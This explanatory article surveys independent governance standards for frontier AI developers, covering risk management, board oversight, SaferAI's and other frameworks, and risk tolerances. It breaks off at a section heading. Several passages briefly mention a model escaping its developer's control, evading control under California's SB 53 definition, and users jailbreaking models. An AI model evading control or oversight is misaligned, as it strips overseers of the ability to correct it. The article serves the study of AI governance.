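# Independent governance standards for frontier AI developers

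## How companies ordinarily manage risk, and which harms that leaves out

Independent governance standards for frontier AI developers are published expectations for how companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models should manage the dangers those models pose to other people. Nonprofits, research institutes and academics write them, without government authority. They cover how much risk a company may impose on the public, who inside the company is responsible for that risk, what the board has to know and who checks. They focus mainly on societal-scale harm, which falls mostly on the public and is too large for the company that caused it to pay for. Examples include mass casualties and the failure of a country's power grid.

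Much of what these standards require comes from ordinary practice at large companies, which have long had risk officers and internal auditors. AI developers were slow to adopt it. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared developers' published safety policies with established risk management and found that the policies generally neither built on nor referred to its literature. The people who wrote the standards also think ordinary corporate practice leaves out some harms.

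### Enterprise risk management

Companies manage risk through what they call enterprise risk management, the company-wide practice of identifying and treating threats to their own objectives. Two descriptions of it are widely used. One is ISO 31000, a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. The guidelines, titled *Risk management* (2018), are 16 pages long and suit any organisation in any sector. The other comes from COSO, a private American body funded by five associations of accountants, finance executives and internal auditors.

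ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. A company first sets its risk criteria, which state how much risk, and of what type, it may take relative to its objectives. It then follows four steps, illustrated below with a hypothetical dairy that makes soft cheese.

The dairy first identifies its risks, such as a batch contaminated with listeria, a bacterium that can kill. It then analyzes each risk by estimating how likely the event is, what its consequences would be and how well the existing controls work. From its own test results and other producers' recalls, the dairy estimates that a contaminated batch will reach the shops about once in twenty years and cost $40 million in recalls, lawsuits and lost sales, or $2 million a year on average. Next, it evaluates the risk by comparing that figure with its criteria. If the board has ruled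 that no single food hazard may have an expected cost of more than $500,000 a year, the dairy has to act.

The dairy's response to the risk is called treatment, and ISO lists seven options for it. The dairy could avoid the risk by no longer making the cheese. It could remove the source by tearing out the old drain where the bacteria breed, lower the likelihood by testing every batch before it ships, or reduce the consequences by printing codes on the boxes so that a recall covers only one day's production. It could share the risk by buying insurance. It could also keep the risk, provided someone decides to do so knowingly, or even take on more of it to pursue an opportunity. ISO describes the choice as balancing the benefit to the company's objectives against the cost and effort. The dairy then monitors the result and repeats the process. Campos and colleagues cite a 2005 review by Raz and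 Hillson that found much the same sequence in most industries, so little of this is specific to ISO.

COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) covers similar ground in twenty principles but starts from strategy. Management proposes a "risk appetite" along with the strategy, and the board challenges both. Risk becomes something to take deliberately as well as something to avoid. The benefits COSO promises include a wider range of opportunities and steadier performance.

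Companies may not manage risk in practice the way the manuals describe. *COSO Releases Board Governance and ERM Guidance* (Lamb, 2026) reports on a global survey of risk professionals for COSO. More than half said their programme was still regarded mainly as a compliance or assurance function, and only 7% described it as fully integrated into strategic decisions. The respondents may have had some interest in a bigger role for themselves, and 98% thought risk management should be more strategic. Even allowing for that, 7% is low, and the existence of a risk programme is poor evidence that it changes what a company decides.

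### The three lines model

Companies also have to divide responsibility for managing risk, and they commonly use the three lines model, maintained by the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association. The first line is the people who run the work and manage its risks. The second line is the specialists who advise and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board and checks the other two. Radical Compliance's *IIA Unveils New Three Lines Model* puts sales, research and product development in the first line, and central departments such as legal and human resources in the second.

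At the dairy, the plant manager and the cheesemakers are the first line. They decide how to clean the vats and when to ship a batch. The food-safety department writes the testing rule and objects when the manager wants to ship before the laboratory has reported. The internal auditor compares fifty shipping records with the laboratory's dates and tells the board that six batches shipped before their results were reported. The arrangement is useful because these people want different things. The manager's bonus depends on output, and the food-safety officer has to get along with the manager every day, but the auditor can report to the board without going through either of them.

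In 2020 the IIA shortened "three lines of defense" to "three lines", after critics complained that the word "defense" made companies think too much about reducing risk and too little about taking the right risks. The IIA's *IIA Issues Important Update to Three Lines Model* (2020) describes risk-based decisions as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. The IIA revised the model again in July 2026. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, the new version addresses the board first and reaffirms that a head of internal audit who takes on second-line work needs safeguards for the auditors' independence.

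A company can follow all of this and still look for the wrong harms. The dairy's auditor checks whether staff follow the listeria rule. Someone has to decide earlier, when the company chooses its objectives, whether the rule protects the right people.

### Losses that fall outside the company

Enterprise risk management at a dairy protects customers fairly well, for reasons that have little to do with the dairy's goodwill. Customers who fall ill sue, and the dairy has enough money to compensate them. Other customers stop buying its cheese. Insurers use past recalls to set premiums and charge more for a dirty plant. Food inspectors hold competing dairies to the same rules, so a careful dairy loses little business by being careful. These protections are all weak or absent for societal-scale harm from AI.

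If risk is the effect of uncertainty on a company's objectives, then harm to people outside the company counts only as far as it affects the company. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft guide to what companies should report about AI, distinguishes "risks" from "impacts", which are effects on people, society and the environment. "Risks" are what could affect the company's prospects, meaning its cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. If somebody started an epidemic with a model's help, the impact would be enormous, but the risk in this sense would be only as large as the damage to the developer's finances.

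It would be unfair to call ISO blind to outsiders. Its definition of a stakeholder takes in anyone whom a decision affects, and ISO advises companies to consult such people, to weigh the consequences for them and to justify their choices on more than economic grounds. A developer could write "no mass casualties" into its objectives tomorrow, and the four steps would then work on that objective as they do on any other. But ISO leaves the choice of objectives to the company. It also leaves open what happens when nothing works: where no treatment reduces a risk enough, the guidance is to record the risk and keep it under review. Giving up the activity is on the list of options, and no clause obliges a company to take it. (ISO may yet go further. ISO lists a working group on "Societal risk management" in the same committee that is revising ISO 31000.)

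The people who would suffer also have little power to put pressure on the developer. Victims of an attack on a power grid may never have bought anything from it, in which case they have no contract with it and no business to withdraw. They could sue, but limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested, so once the company's assets are gone, the remaining victims get nothing.

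Insurance normally compensates victims and discourages carelessness by charging careless companies higher premiums. Both functions depend on a record of past losses and an insurer with enough capital. No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of this size, so no such record exists, and losses in the trillions would exceed what any insurer could pay. ISO acknowledges that, for risks in general, highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which matters most when the consequences are severe. It recommends combining several techniques.

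To take invented figures, suppose a developer's models carry a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected loss to the public is $100 billion a year. If the company is worth $1 trillion and the disaster would wipe it out, its owners expect to lose 1% of that, or $10 billion a year. They bear a tenth of the expected loss, and the other $90 billion a year does not appear in their accounts.

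The split distorts some decisions more than others, as two possible safeguards show.

| Situation | Expected public loss per year | Expected company loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard: 1% chance of $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Safeguard that halves the chance to 0.5% | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Safeguard that cuts the harm to $2 trillion | $20 billion | $10 billion |

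Halving the chance of disaster is worth $50 billion a year to the public but only $5 billion to the company. If the safeguard costs $20 billion a year, a company that follows its own interest will turn it down. Reducing the size of the disaster from $10 trillion to $2 trillion would save the public $80 billion a year, but it is worth nothing to the owners because either disaster would ruin them. So a developer that considers only its own finances will underspend on prevention and have no financial reason to prepare for containing a catastrophe that is already under way.

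Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose that skipping some tests would let the company release a model ahead of a rival and earn an extra $15 billion this year, but would raise the chance of disaster from 1% to 2%. The owners' expected loss rises by $10 billion, so they still gain $5 billion on average, while the public's expected loss rises by $100 billion. A company that runs the tests may lose the $15 billion to a rival that skips them, and the public then gains little from the company's restraint.

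### How far reputation, liability and staff narrow the gap

Defenders of ordinary practice point out that companies already have reasons to be careful. Companies care about their reputation long before a disaster, and courts can make them pay damages. Engineers who think their employer is reckless can refuse the work or leave, and a frontier developer depends on a small number of people whom its rivals would hire. These pressures may be enough for the smaller harms that make up most of a company's risk register.

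For the largest harms, damages and lost customers are also limited by what the owners have to lose. They are already included in the example's $10 billion, which assumes that the disaster costs the owners everything. That figure may even be too high. If victims could prove only half the time that the company's model was to blame, and the company otherwise carried on unharmed, the owners' expected loss would fall to $5 billion. Better liability law could bring it back up to $10 billion, but not to $100 billion, because victims can't collect more than the company is worth.

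Some pressures hurt a company even in years when nothing goes wrong, so the size of the eventual disaster doesn't limit them. Examples are resignations, customers who insist on evidence of safety before they sign, and fines for near misses. To make the company behave as though it bore the whole $100 billion itself, such pressures would have to cost a careless developer a further $90 billion a year, or 9% of its value. Staff and customers would need to know a great deal about what happens inside the company to exert pressure on anything like that scale. Many employees also own shares, which gives them a reason to want an early release.

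Shareholders and executives may have reasons for caution beyond the developer's own potential losses. Big index funds own shares in companies across the economy, so a $10 trillion disaster would cost them far more than their stake in one developer. That gives them a financial motive to ask for caution, but they don't run the company, and each owns only part of it. Executives would have to live with the effects of a disaster like everyone else, and may care a good deal about preventing one. In some companies, that concern could well be the strongest restraint, but outsiders can't measure it, and it may be lost when an executive leaves.

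Other dangerous industries don't rely on such motives. Campos and colleagues point out that in aviation, a public regulator sets a maximum rate of catastrophic accidents, and manufacturers have to stay within it. They want AI to have a risk tolerance that reflects what society will accept, ideally set by regulators through a democratic process. Until then, they ask developers to publish their own tolerance so that others can criticise it. Independent groups typically publish requests like this, which raises the question of what authority their documents have.

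### What counts as a standard, and who counts as independent

In the strictest sense, a standard is a text against which a company can be certified. ISO 9001, on quality management, is a familiar example. A company hires a certification firm, which audits it and issues a certificate, and an accreditation body oversees the certification firms. *Revision of ISO 9001 progressing to final stage*, a notice from the certification firm DNV, warns certificate holders that they will have to move to the coming edition, probably within three years.

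ISO 31000 comes from the same organisation, which says that companies cannot use it for certification, though auditors may use it as guidance. For each edition, a committee of experts first agrees a draft, which at least 75% of the national bodies that vote must then approve (ISO, 2026). The third edition is still at the committee stage. Professional associations publish COSO's framework and the three lines model without a vote of national bodies, and companies adopt them because boards, auditors and regulators recognise the vocabulary.

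For frontier AI developers, the word "standard" usually has an even looser sense, meaning a published set of expectations definite enough for an outsider to judge whether a company meets them. Nobody issues a certificate, and a company that ignores the expectations breaks no law. Some publishers avoid the word. Partnership on AI, for example, says its recommendations introduce no new reporting standard and only help companies apply existing ones to AI. The label matters less than whether the expectations are precise enough to show when a company has failed to meet them, and whether anyone with access to the facts is checking.

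An independent group, as the term is used here, publishes standards and is neither a government nor controlled by the companies it judges. Such a group can still be open to considerable influence, because it can take money from a donor who holds shares in a developer, or hire a developer's former employees, as long as it discloses those ties. Partnership on AI has AI companies among its partners, which a reader would want to know before relying on it to judge them.

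The older frameworks have similar ties. COSO's sponsors include the associations of accountants and internal auditors, whose members earn their living from the kind of work COSO recommends, and the accounting firm PwC wrote the 2017 text. COSO discloses both facts in the opening pages, so readers can take them into account.

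## The published standards and the groups behind them

Someone setting up governance at a frontier AI developer can choose among several independent, voluntary documents. The best starting point is probably the framework from SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management. In it, Campos and colleagues describe who should make decisions about risk, who should challenge those decisions and who should check the results. Most of the alternatives are either broader, with little about catastrophes, or narrower, with more about tests and safeguards than about boards.

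### What SaferAI's framework covers

SaferAI published its framework as a research paper in February 2025. The framework's four functions are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. To see what they involve, suppose a developer is planning a model that will be unusually good at finding flaws in software.

The developer first works through the dangers that researchers already know about, using the literature and catalogues such as the AI Risk Repository. Campos and colleagues let it leave out a risk only if scientists agree that the risk is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model, and it has to document the reason. Scientific agreement is hard to get on many AI risks, so a manager who finds an attack on a water supply far-fetched would usually have to keep it on the list, whereas a manager in an ordinary company could leave it off.

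The developer also has to look for dangers that nobody has listed, using open-ended red teaming. People inside and outside the company try to get harmful results from the model without a fixed set of categories to work through. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can take in very long documents. A user could paste in papers relevant to biological weapons, and the model could learn enough from them to help, even if it hadn't picked up the knowledge in training. A developer that considered only what the model learned in training might miss this. The red team needs enough expertise, time and access to find such dangers, and the company has to promise not to suppress what outsiders report. If a finding looks serious, the developer revises its estimate of the risk.

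Identification ends with risk modelling, which means writing out, step by step, how a danger could turn into harm. Nuclear engineers do this with event trees, which run forward from a first failure to its consequences, and fault trees, which run backward from an accident to its possible causes. For the hypothetical developer, a very simple event tree might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Step | Without the model | With the model | With the model and a filter |
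|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on water companies per year | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Attackers find a usable flaw | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| They then reach the control system | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| They then cut off the supply | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected cut-offs in ten years | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The table shows that the developer should test how much the model helps attackers find usable flaws. It also shows that filtering the model's answers helps but still leaves the public worse off than before the release. Without a risk model like this, the developer would have a test score but no good way to say what it means for the water supply.

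The percentages are the weak point because nobody has decades of records on criminals who use AI models, the way nuclear engineers have records of how often a valve sticks. Campos and colleagues would rely on experts' estimates, based on measurements where possible, and they concede that connecting a model's capabilities to quantities of harm remains difficult. A developer could still learn a good deal from listing the steps, even if it doubted every number in the table.

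In the second function, analysis and evaluation, the developer sets a risk tolerance and works out which test results should trigger which safeguards. Treatment then means putting those safeguards in place, and Campos and colleagues divide them into three groups:

- *Containment* controls who can get at the model, and keeps a model that acts on its own from getting out. Examples are isolated storage for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a list of the only programs allowed to run, and checks on insiders.
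- *Deployment measures* limit what users can do with the model. The developer can filter questions and answers, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and find out who its customers are.
- *Assurance processes* provide positive evidence that a model will not cause serious harm even though it is capable of it.

The third group hardly existed when SaferAI published. Campos and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for large language models, so they ask developers for a credible plan to develop one, with its assumptions stated. That request is reasonable, but it leaves a gap where the dangers are greatest, because a company can meet it before it has the evidence.

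### When to do the work

An AI model could conceivably escape its developer's control during training, so Campos and colleagues want tests to continue through training and after release. They would schedule tests by the growth in computing power used and also by the calendar, since a company can improve a finished model with better prompts or new tools. Testers have to try as hard as a real attacker would to bring out dangerous abilities, and outside parties should vet the methods and be able to run their own tests.

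Most of the other work can come before the final training run. Developers can often forecast roughly how capable a model will be from the computing power and data that go into it, so they can decide early which safeguards they will need. Secure storage in particular can take a long time to build. Starting early also has a commercial advantage. A safety team that asks for six more months a year before release may only change the plan, but one that asks in the week of the release will face opposition from everyone who has promised customers a product.

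Forecasts can be wrong, so Campos and colleagues still require measurements throughout training. A company that did everything on time could still get unexpectedly bad results close to release. They say it must pause development if it cannot put the required safeguards in place.

The developer tracks all this in a risk register. Each entry names the risk's owner and gives the level of risk from the company's riskiest model, before and after safeguards. It also lists the warning signs the company monitors, how well the safeguards are working, which warning signs require which safeguards, and an action plan with dates, responsibilities and resources. For somebody judging a company from inside, the register is a good document to ask for early, because an entry with no owner or no date is easy to spot without technical knowledge.

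### The governance part of the framework

Campos and colleagues divide risk governance into six categories. Three concern decisions inside the company, two concern independent oversight within its structure, and one concerns what it tells outsiders.

| Category | What the company sets up | Problem it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | Senior managers who own particular risks, a senior risk committee, go/no-go rules and a fast route for urgent cases | Slow or improvised decisions when risk changes quickly |
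| Advice and challenge | A chief risk officer and a central risk team, who do not take the risk decisions themselves | Deadlines that push safety aside |
| Culture | Leaders who talk seriously about risk, and safe ways for staff to raise concerns | Bad news that never reaches the top |
| Oversight | A board committee for audit or risk | Managers who favour short-term results |
| Audit | Internal and external auditors with no part in the work they check | Risk management that exists only for show |
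| Transparency | Public information on risks, governance and incidents | A public that cannot judge the company |

Most of these would be familiar at a large bank. Culture is perhaps the hardest to set up, because a company cannot create it by appointing someone. Campos and colleagues point to aviation, where people can report problems without retaliation, and want AI developers to have anonymous reporting as well. They think this is especially important in AI because staff may discover new dangers by chance.

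Reports of problems can easily get lost on their way up a company. For example, if there are four layers of management between an engineer and the chief executive, and each passes on 70% of the bad news it receives, only about 24% reaches the chief executive. This can happen without anyone lying, if managers leave out the problems that seem minor or might still go away. Employees who can report directly to the risk team or the board bypass those layers.

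American listed companies already use their annual reports to disclose the risks they face. Under the transparency standards Campos and colleagues propose, an AI developer would also have to disclose the risks its products pose to society, publish how its governance works, and report incidents to regulators or an industry body.

A more modest 2025 proposal, apparently from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, presents seven risk governance components as a "minimum viable product", the least a developer could reasonably start with. Reluctant managers are more likely to accept a minimum than a complete system, but they may then decide that the minimum is enough.

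Campos and colleagues argue for SaferAI's framework mainly by drawing on aviation, nuclear power and finance, and they report no trial of the whole framework at an AI developer. Named owners and independent auditors would probably help at an AI company for the same reasons they help elsewhere. How much they would help is unknown, and banks with all these arrangements have still failed.

### General AI standards and Berkeley's version for frontier models

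A developer that already uses a general AI standard doesn't need to start again. The best-known American one is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. NIST published the first version in January 2023 after consulting companies and public bodies. The framework calls on companies to define who is responsible for AI risk, including at board level, and describes the qualities of a trustworthy system, such as reliability, safety and security.

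NIST wrote its framework for every organisation that builds or uses AI, including hospitals with software that reads X-rays and banks with software that approves loans. The framework gives a frontier developer a sensible way to organise its work, but because it is so broad, the developer still has to decide how to test whether a model could help somebody make a pathogen, and what to do if it could.

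Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to supply some of that detail. Their profile for general-purpose AI takes NIST's headings and adds guidance for developers of large models. The first version appeared in 2023 and version 1.1 in January 2025. Campos and colleagues call the 2023 text detailed and comprehensive. The profile is probably the easiest choice for a company whose staff already use NIST's categories, since they can add to their existing structure.

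SaferAI's framework also fits alongside NIST's, because the functions largely correspond:

| SaferAI's function | NIST's function |
|---|---|
| Risk identification | Map |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Measure |
| Risk treatment | Manage |
| Risk governance | Govern |

Campos and colleagues followed NIST in making governance a separate function, whereas older accounts of risk management often include it in planning. They thought AI needed more emphasis on governance because the industry has little regulation and little experience of managing risk. An AI developer has to build most of its arrangements itself, while a new aircraft manufacturer starts with a regulator, a body of rules and a supply of workers who know them.

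ISO/IEC 42001 is the obvious choice for a company that needs a certificate. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. A certification firm can audit a company against those requirements. A related standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on AI risk management, but companies can't be certified against it.

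An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives customers decent evidence that a company's management is orderly, but much weaker evidence that a model is safe. The auditor examines whether the company has a management system that meets the requirements and whether it follows that system. As with ISO 31000, the company still chooses many of its own objectives, so a well-run developer could accept a level of danger that most of the public would reject. Orderly management does make a company easier to audit for other things.

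A formal standard specifically for frontier AI may follow. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), a committee called INCITS is developing a *Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI*. ANSI has accredited INCITS to develop standards, so the framework would have more formal standing than a nonprofit's paper. In June 2026 ANSI was still inviting people to help shape it, and companies cannot adopt it until the text is finished.

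### The Chinese framework

Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. Its title is almost the same as that of SaferAI's framework, so citations need the publisher's name to distinguish the two. Like SaferAI's, it covers risk management from identifying risks to governance.

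Its most distinctive feature is a pair of thresholds. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a level of risk the developer should not accept. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model with routine monitoring. Between the two lines, it needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses the model. Above the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

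The colours are useful in a large company because a director with no technical training can understand that a model has crossed a yellow line and ask what has changed as a result. But their usefulness depends on where the company draws the lines. If it puts its red line at a danger that no model will reach for years, the line will give it no reason to stop anything until then.

A developer in China may also find this text easier to adopt than an American or European one, since its publishers work in the same language and under the same government. Companies elsewhere can use it to check their own assumptions, because dangers that appear in both the Chinese and the Western texts are harder to dismiss as the preoccupation of one group of researchers.

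### Guidelight and AVERI

Guidelight AI Standards is a nonprofit that publishes standards and assesses companies. It launched in May 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI lab's safety systems are falling behind* that Steven Adler, a former head of safety work at OpenAI, founded it. Guidelight's control standard covers whether developers can keep their own AI systems under control. In August 2026, the group published an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI on that subject.

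Control and corporate governance are connected but separate subjects. A company might have excellent technical means of stopping a model but nobody with clear authority to use them, or it might have a diligent board and monthly reports from a risk officer but no way to stop the model. A director can therefore learn little about boards, risk owners and auditors from an assessment of control.

Guidelight relied on documents that the companies had published. Nolan notes that a weak result can therefore reflect poor disclosure rather than missing safeguards. Conversely, a company may publicly describe a safeguard that works badly in practice. Outsiders can repeat this kind of assessment cheaply, and it puts pressure on companies to publish more, but checking whether the documents are true requires access to the company.

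AVERI, another new nonprofit, works on that kind of access. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had founded it to promote outside audits and help set standards for them.

### What companies write for themselves

The independent texts are easy to confuse with the frontier safety frameworks that developers write about their own models. METR, an American nonprofit best known for testing what AI models can do, surveyed these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that they set out how companies will evaluate models for severe risks and reduce those risks through information security, safeguards on use and measures for accountability.

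Companies began to publish these policies in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more later made the same promise. In one edition of its survey, METR counted twelve companies that had published a policy, so at least eight of the twenty had not.

METR's survey helps a company writing its first policy, because the company can see what its competitors have already promised and would struggle to call the same promise impossible. But the survey describes what companies do, so a vague section on the board's role would count as a common element if all twelve policies had one. Common practice can also be poor, and Campos and colleagues found that the early policies lacked clear risk tolerances, numerical or semi-numerical risk estimates, and systematic ways of finding new risks.

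Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its member companies fund it. Unlike an outside group, its members have the models, the incident records and the engineers, and they may tell each other about weaknesses that they would not publish. Campos and colleagues suggest it as one place where developers could report incidents. The Forum is not independent, because it is an association of the companies being judged. ANSI reports that its executive director, Chris Meserole, has publicly supported the INCITS project. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes another body, the Appia Foundation, that OpenAI helped to set up.

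### How the documents fit together

The documents differ in what they cover, but a developer doesn't have to pick only one.

| Document | Publisher | Date | Status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI's framework | Nonprofit | February 2025 | Voluntary research paper | Governance in detail, plus tests and safeguards |
| Berkeley profile | University researchers | 2023; version 1.1 in January 2025 | Voluntary guidance | Governance, tests and safeguards under NIST's headings |
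| Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory framework | Safety organisation and state-backed laboratory | First version July 2025 | Voluntary guidance | Thresholds, safeguards and governance |
| Guidelight's control standard | Nonprofit | 2026 | Voluntary | Control of AI systems |
| METR's survey | Nonprofit | Covers policies from September 2023 onward | Description only | What companies have promised |
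| NIST's framework | US government agency | First version January 2023 | Voluntary guidance | Governance and risk for any AI |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | December 2023 | Voluntary, with certification | Management system for any AI |
| INCITS project | Accredited standards committee | In development in June 2026 | No finished standard | Risks specific to frontier AI |

In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared the two main families, the safety frameworks specific to frontier AI and the more formal standards. The paper came out of a meeting of specialists. The co-authors, from the University of Oxford, SaferAI, the Ada Lovelace Institute and several other organisations, wrote it to improve risk management in frontier AI.

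The families can complement each other. Suppose the hypothetical developer already has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which commits it to a regular, documented process for assessing risk. SaferAI's framework can supply the content of that process, such as the step-by-step model of an attack on a water company. The developer can then state publicly in its own safety framework which test result will make it add a filter or delay a release. The formal standard makes it more likely that good tests are repeated after the first release, but a company with only that standard might review its risks for years without considering an attack on the water supply.

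A company that combines three documents with different names for the same thing can end up with three registers, three committees and a lot of paperwork, and a small safety team may spend its time matching one document's terms to another's. The company would do better to keep one register and note which requirement each entry meets.

A reader judging a company should also ask which version of a document it used and whether it adopted all of it. A company that describes itself as "aligned with NIST" may have reorganised its decision-making, or may only have copied a few headings into a policy. The reader can check by choosing one risk and asking for its owner, the latest test result and the minutes of the meeting where managers discussed it.

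### Who pays and who writes

Readers can't learn anything about an independent group's donors from its nonprofit status, which means only that no owner takes the profits. The financial ties that matter most are large gifts from people with shares in a developer, payments from developers for tests or advice, and staff who own shares in a developer.

Suppose a nonprofit has an annual budget of $1.5 million, and the donor who provides half of it also owns $500 million of shares in a developer. If a harsh report from the nonprofit lowered the value of those shares by 2%, the donor would lose $10 million, more than thirteen times the annual gift. The donor may be honourable and never mention this, but the staff would still know who pays their salaries, and readers should know too.

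A group that tests unreleased models depends on developers for access, even if it takes no money from them. If the group publishes something that embarrasses a developer, that developer can be slower to answer its emails afterward. Groups that only read public documents, as Guidelight did for its August assessment, avoid this problem but learn less.

Past employment at a developer is another common tie. Adler and Brundage both came from OpenAI, so they know things about how a developer works that few outsiders do. Former employees may also have friends at the company, own shares in it or hold a grievance against it, and these could bias their judgement for or against it. Disqualifying them would be a mistake because it would exclude many of the people best able to spot an empty promise. Publishing their financial interests would be more useful.

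The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a more direct interest, because it trains large models and co-wrote a standard for companies that do the same. Researchers who compare standards can have a stake too. Three of the researchers on the comparison by Ziosi and colleagues worked at SaferAI, including Campos, the lead author of SaferAI's own framework. They know the subject well, but they are not neutral about whether the field needs more of what SaferAI recommends.

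How much this matters depends on what readers want from the group. A company can copy SaferAI's risk register without trusting SaferAI, because it can see for itself whether the register is useful. But readers usually cannot check all the evidence behind a grade, so they have to rely on the people who chose what to count.

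## Deciding how much risk to the public is acceptable

Standards for frontier AI call for developers to have adequate safeguards. No safeguard removes all the danger, so a developer can't know what is adequate until someone decides how much danger may remain. In SaferAI's framework, safeguards are adequate when they keep a risk below a tolerance the developer has stated in advance. The tolerance specifies a harm and a limit on how likely that harm may be. Lawmakers and AI companies have so far written much more about the harms than about the limits on their likelihood.

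### What counts as a catastrophe

California put numbers into its definition. Under SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident also has to involve one of three things, listed in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law:

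- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The legal definition would probably exclude the attack in the earlier water company example, even if thousands fell ill, because people direct it from start to finish. The criminals ask a model to find flaws in software, then break in themselves. The definition would also exclude forty separate attacks that each injured 40 people, because no single incident passes 50. A developer that copied the definition into its own policy could stop tracking both dangers and still comply with the law.

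The figure of 50 is a political choice by legislators. It was 100 in an earlier draft of the bill, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The figure determines which risks a developer must assess and report under SB 53. The definition does not set a yearly probability above which a developer must stop. Developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publish them.

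Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a much higher threshold. Version 3.0 of its frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense to mean the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems. The company deals with California's definition in a separate document. Version 3.4, in effect since July 2026, ties the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons to events at least as bad as COVID-19. An attack that killed 5,000 people would be a hundred times California's figure but still far below that threshold. Two companies that both report a low risk of catastrophe can therefore mean very different things.

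### Yearly limits in aviation and nuclear power

Older industries have numerical limits on risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on setting such limits for AI.

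An AI developer can't simply copy these figures, because the harms differ in size. If it accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 50 people, the expected toll is one death every 200 years. If the event would kill a million people, the same limit allows an expected 100 deaths a year. The developer could instead set a threshold made up of several pairs of likelihood and severity. It might accept 1 in 10,000 a year for an event that kills 50 and 1 in 100 million for one that kills 500,000, which have the same expected toll. Many people would want an even stricter limit for the larger event, because a society recovers more easily from many small disasters than from one enormous one.

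The developer also has to say what the limit applies to. Aviation risk is measured per flight hour and nuclear risk per plant, but an AI limit could cover one model, one company or the whole industry. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society will accept from AI systems. If that total were 1 in 10,000 a year and ten developers shared it equally, each developer's limit would be about 1 in 100,000. A developer that set its own limit at 1 in 10,000 would take the allowance for all ten.

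### From a tolerance to a required safeguard

SaferAI's procedure starts by setting a risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues would like developers eventually to express it as probability times severity per year. For now, they accept a described scenario with a probability attached. Their example, a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, is meant only to show the format. As an actual limit it would be extremely lax, a thousand times looser than 1 in 10,000. They ask developers to consult the public and to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a detailed cost-benefit analysis.

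The developer can treat the risk tolerance as a budget and divide it among dangers. A company that wants its model to be very good at programming might allot more of it to cyberattacks and less to everything else. The developer then models step by step how each harm could happen, as in the table of attacks on water companies.

The next step is to turn the model of harm into things that staff can measure. A key risk indicator shows how dangerous an AI model could be. It is usually a score on a test of a hazardous skill, but some indicators come from outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. A key control indicator shows how well a safeguard works. For a filter, it could be the number of times a month that users trick the model into answering requests it should refuse (jailbreaks). For protection against theft of the model's weights, it could be a security grade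 that outsiders have audited.

The developer pairs the two kinds of indicator, so that when a risk indicator reaches a certain level, a control indicator must reach a matching level. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The developer must then reach the third level on a scale of security against theft to keep the yearly chance of roughly $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

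Experts have to estimate how a test score relates to the risk of a real attack. Campos and colleagues suggest a Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. The organisers might ask which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. A test built from such tasks would measure danger better than an ordinary benchmark, whose designers may have had no particular attack in mind.

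Once a developer sets any two of the tolerance, the risk level and the safeguard level, the third follows. In theory, it could train a more dangerous model and add stronger safeguards to match. Campos and colleagues point out that few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so in practice the developer mostly has to work with the safeguards available and limit what the model can do.

### How often a safeguard may fail

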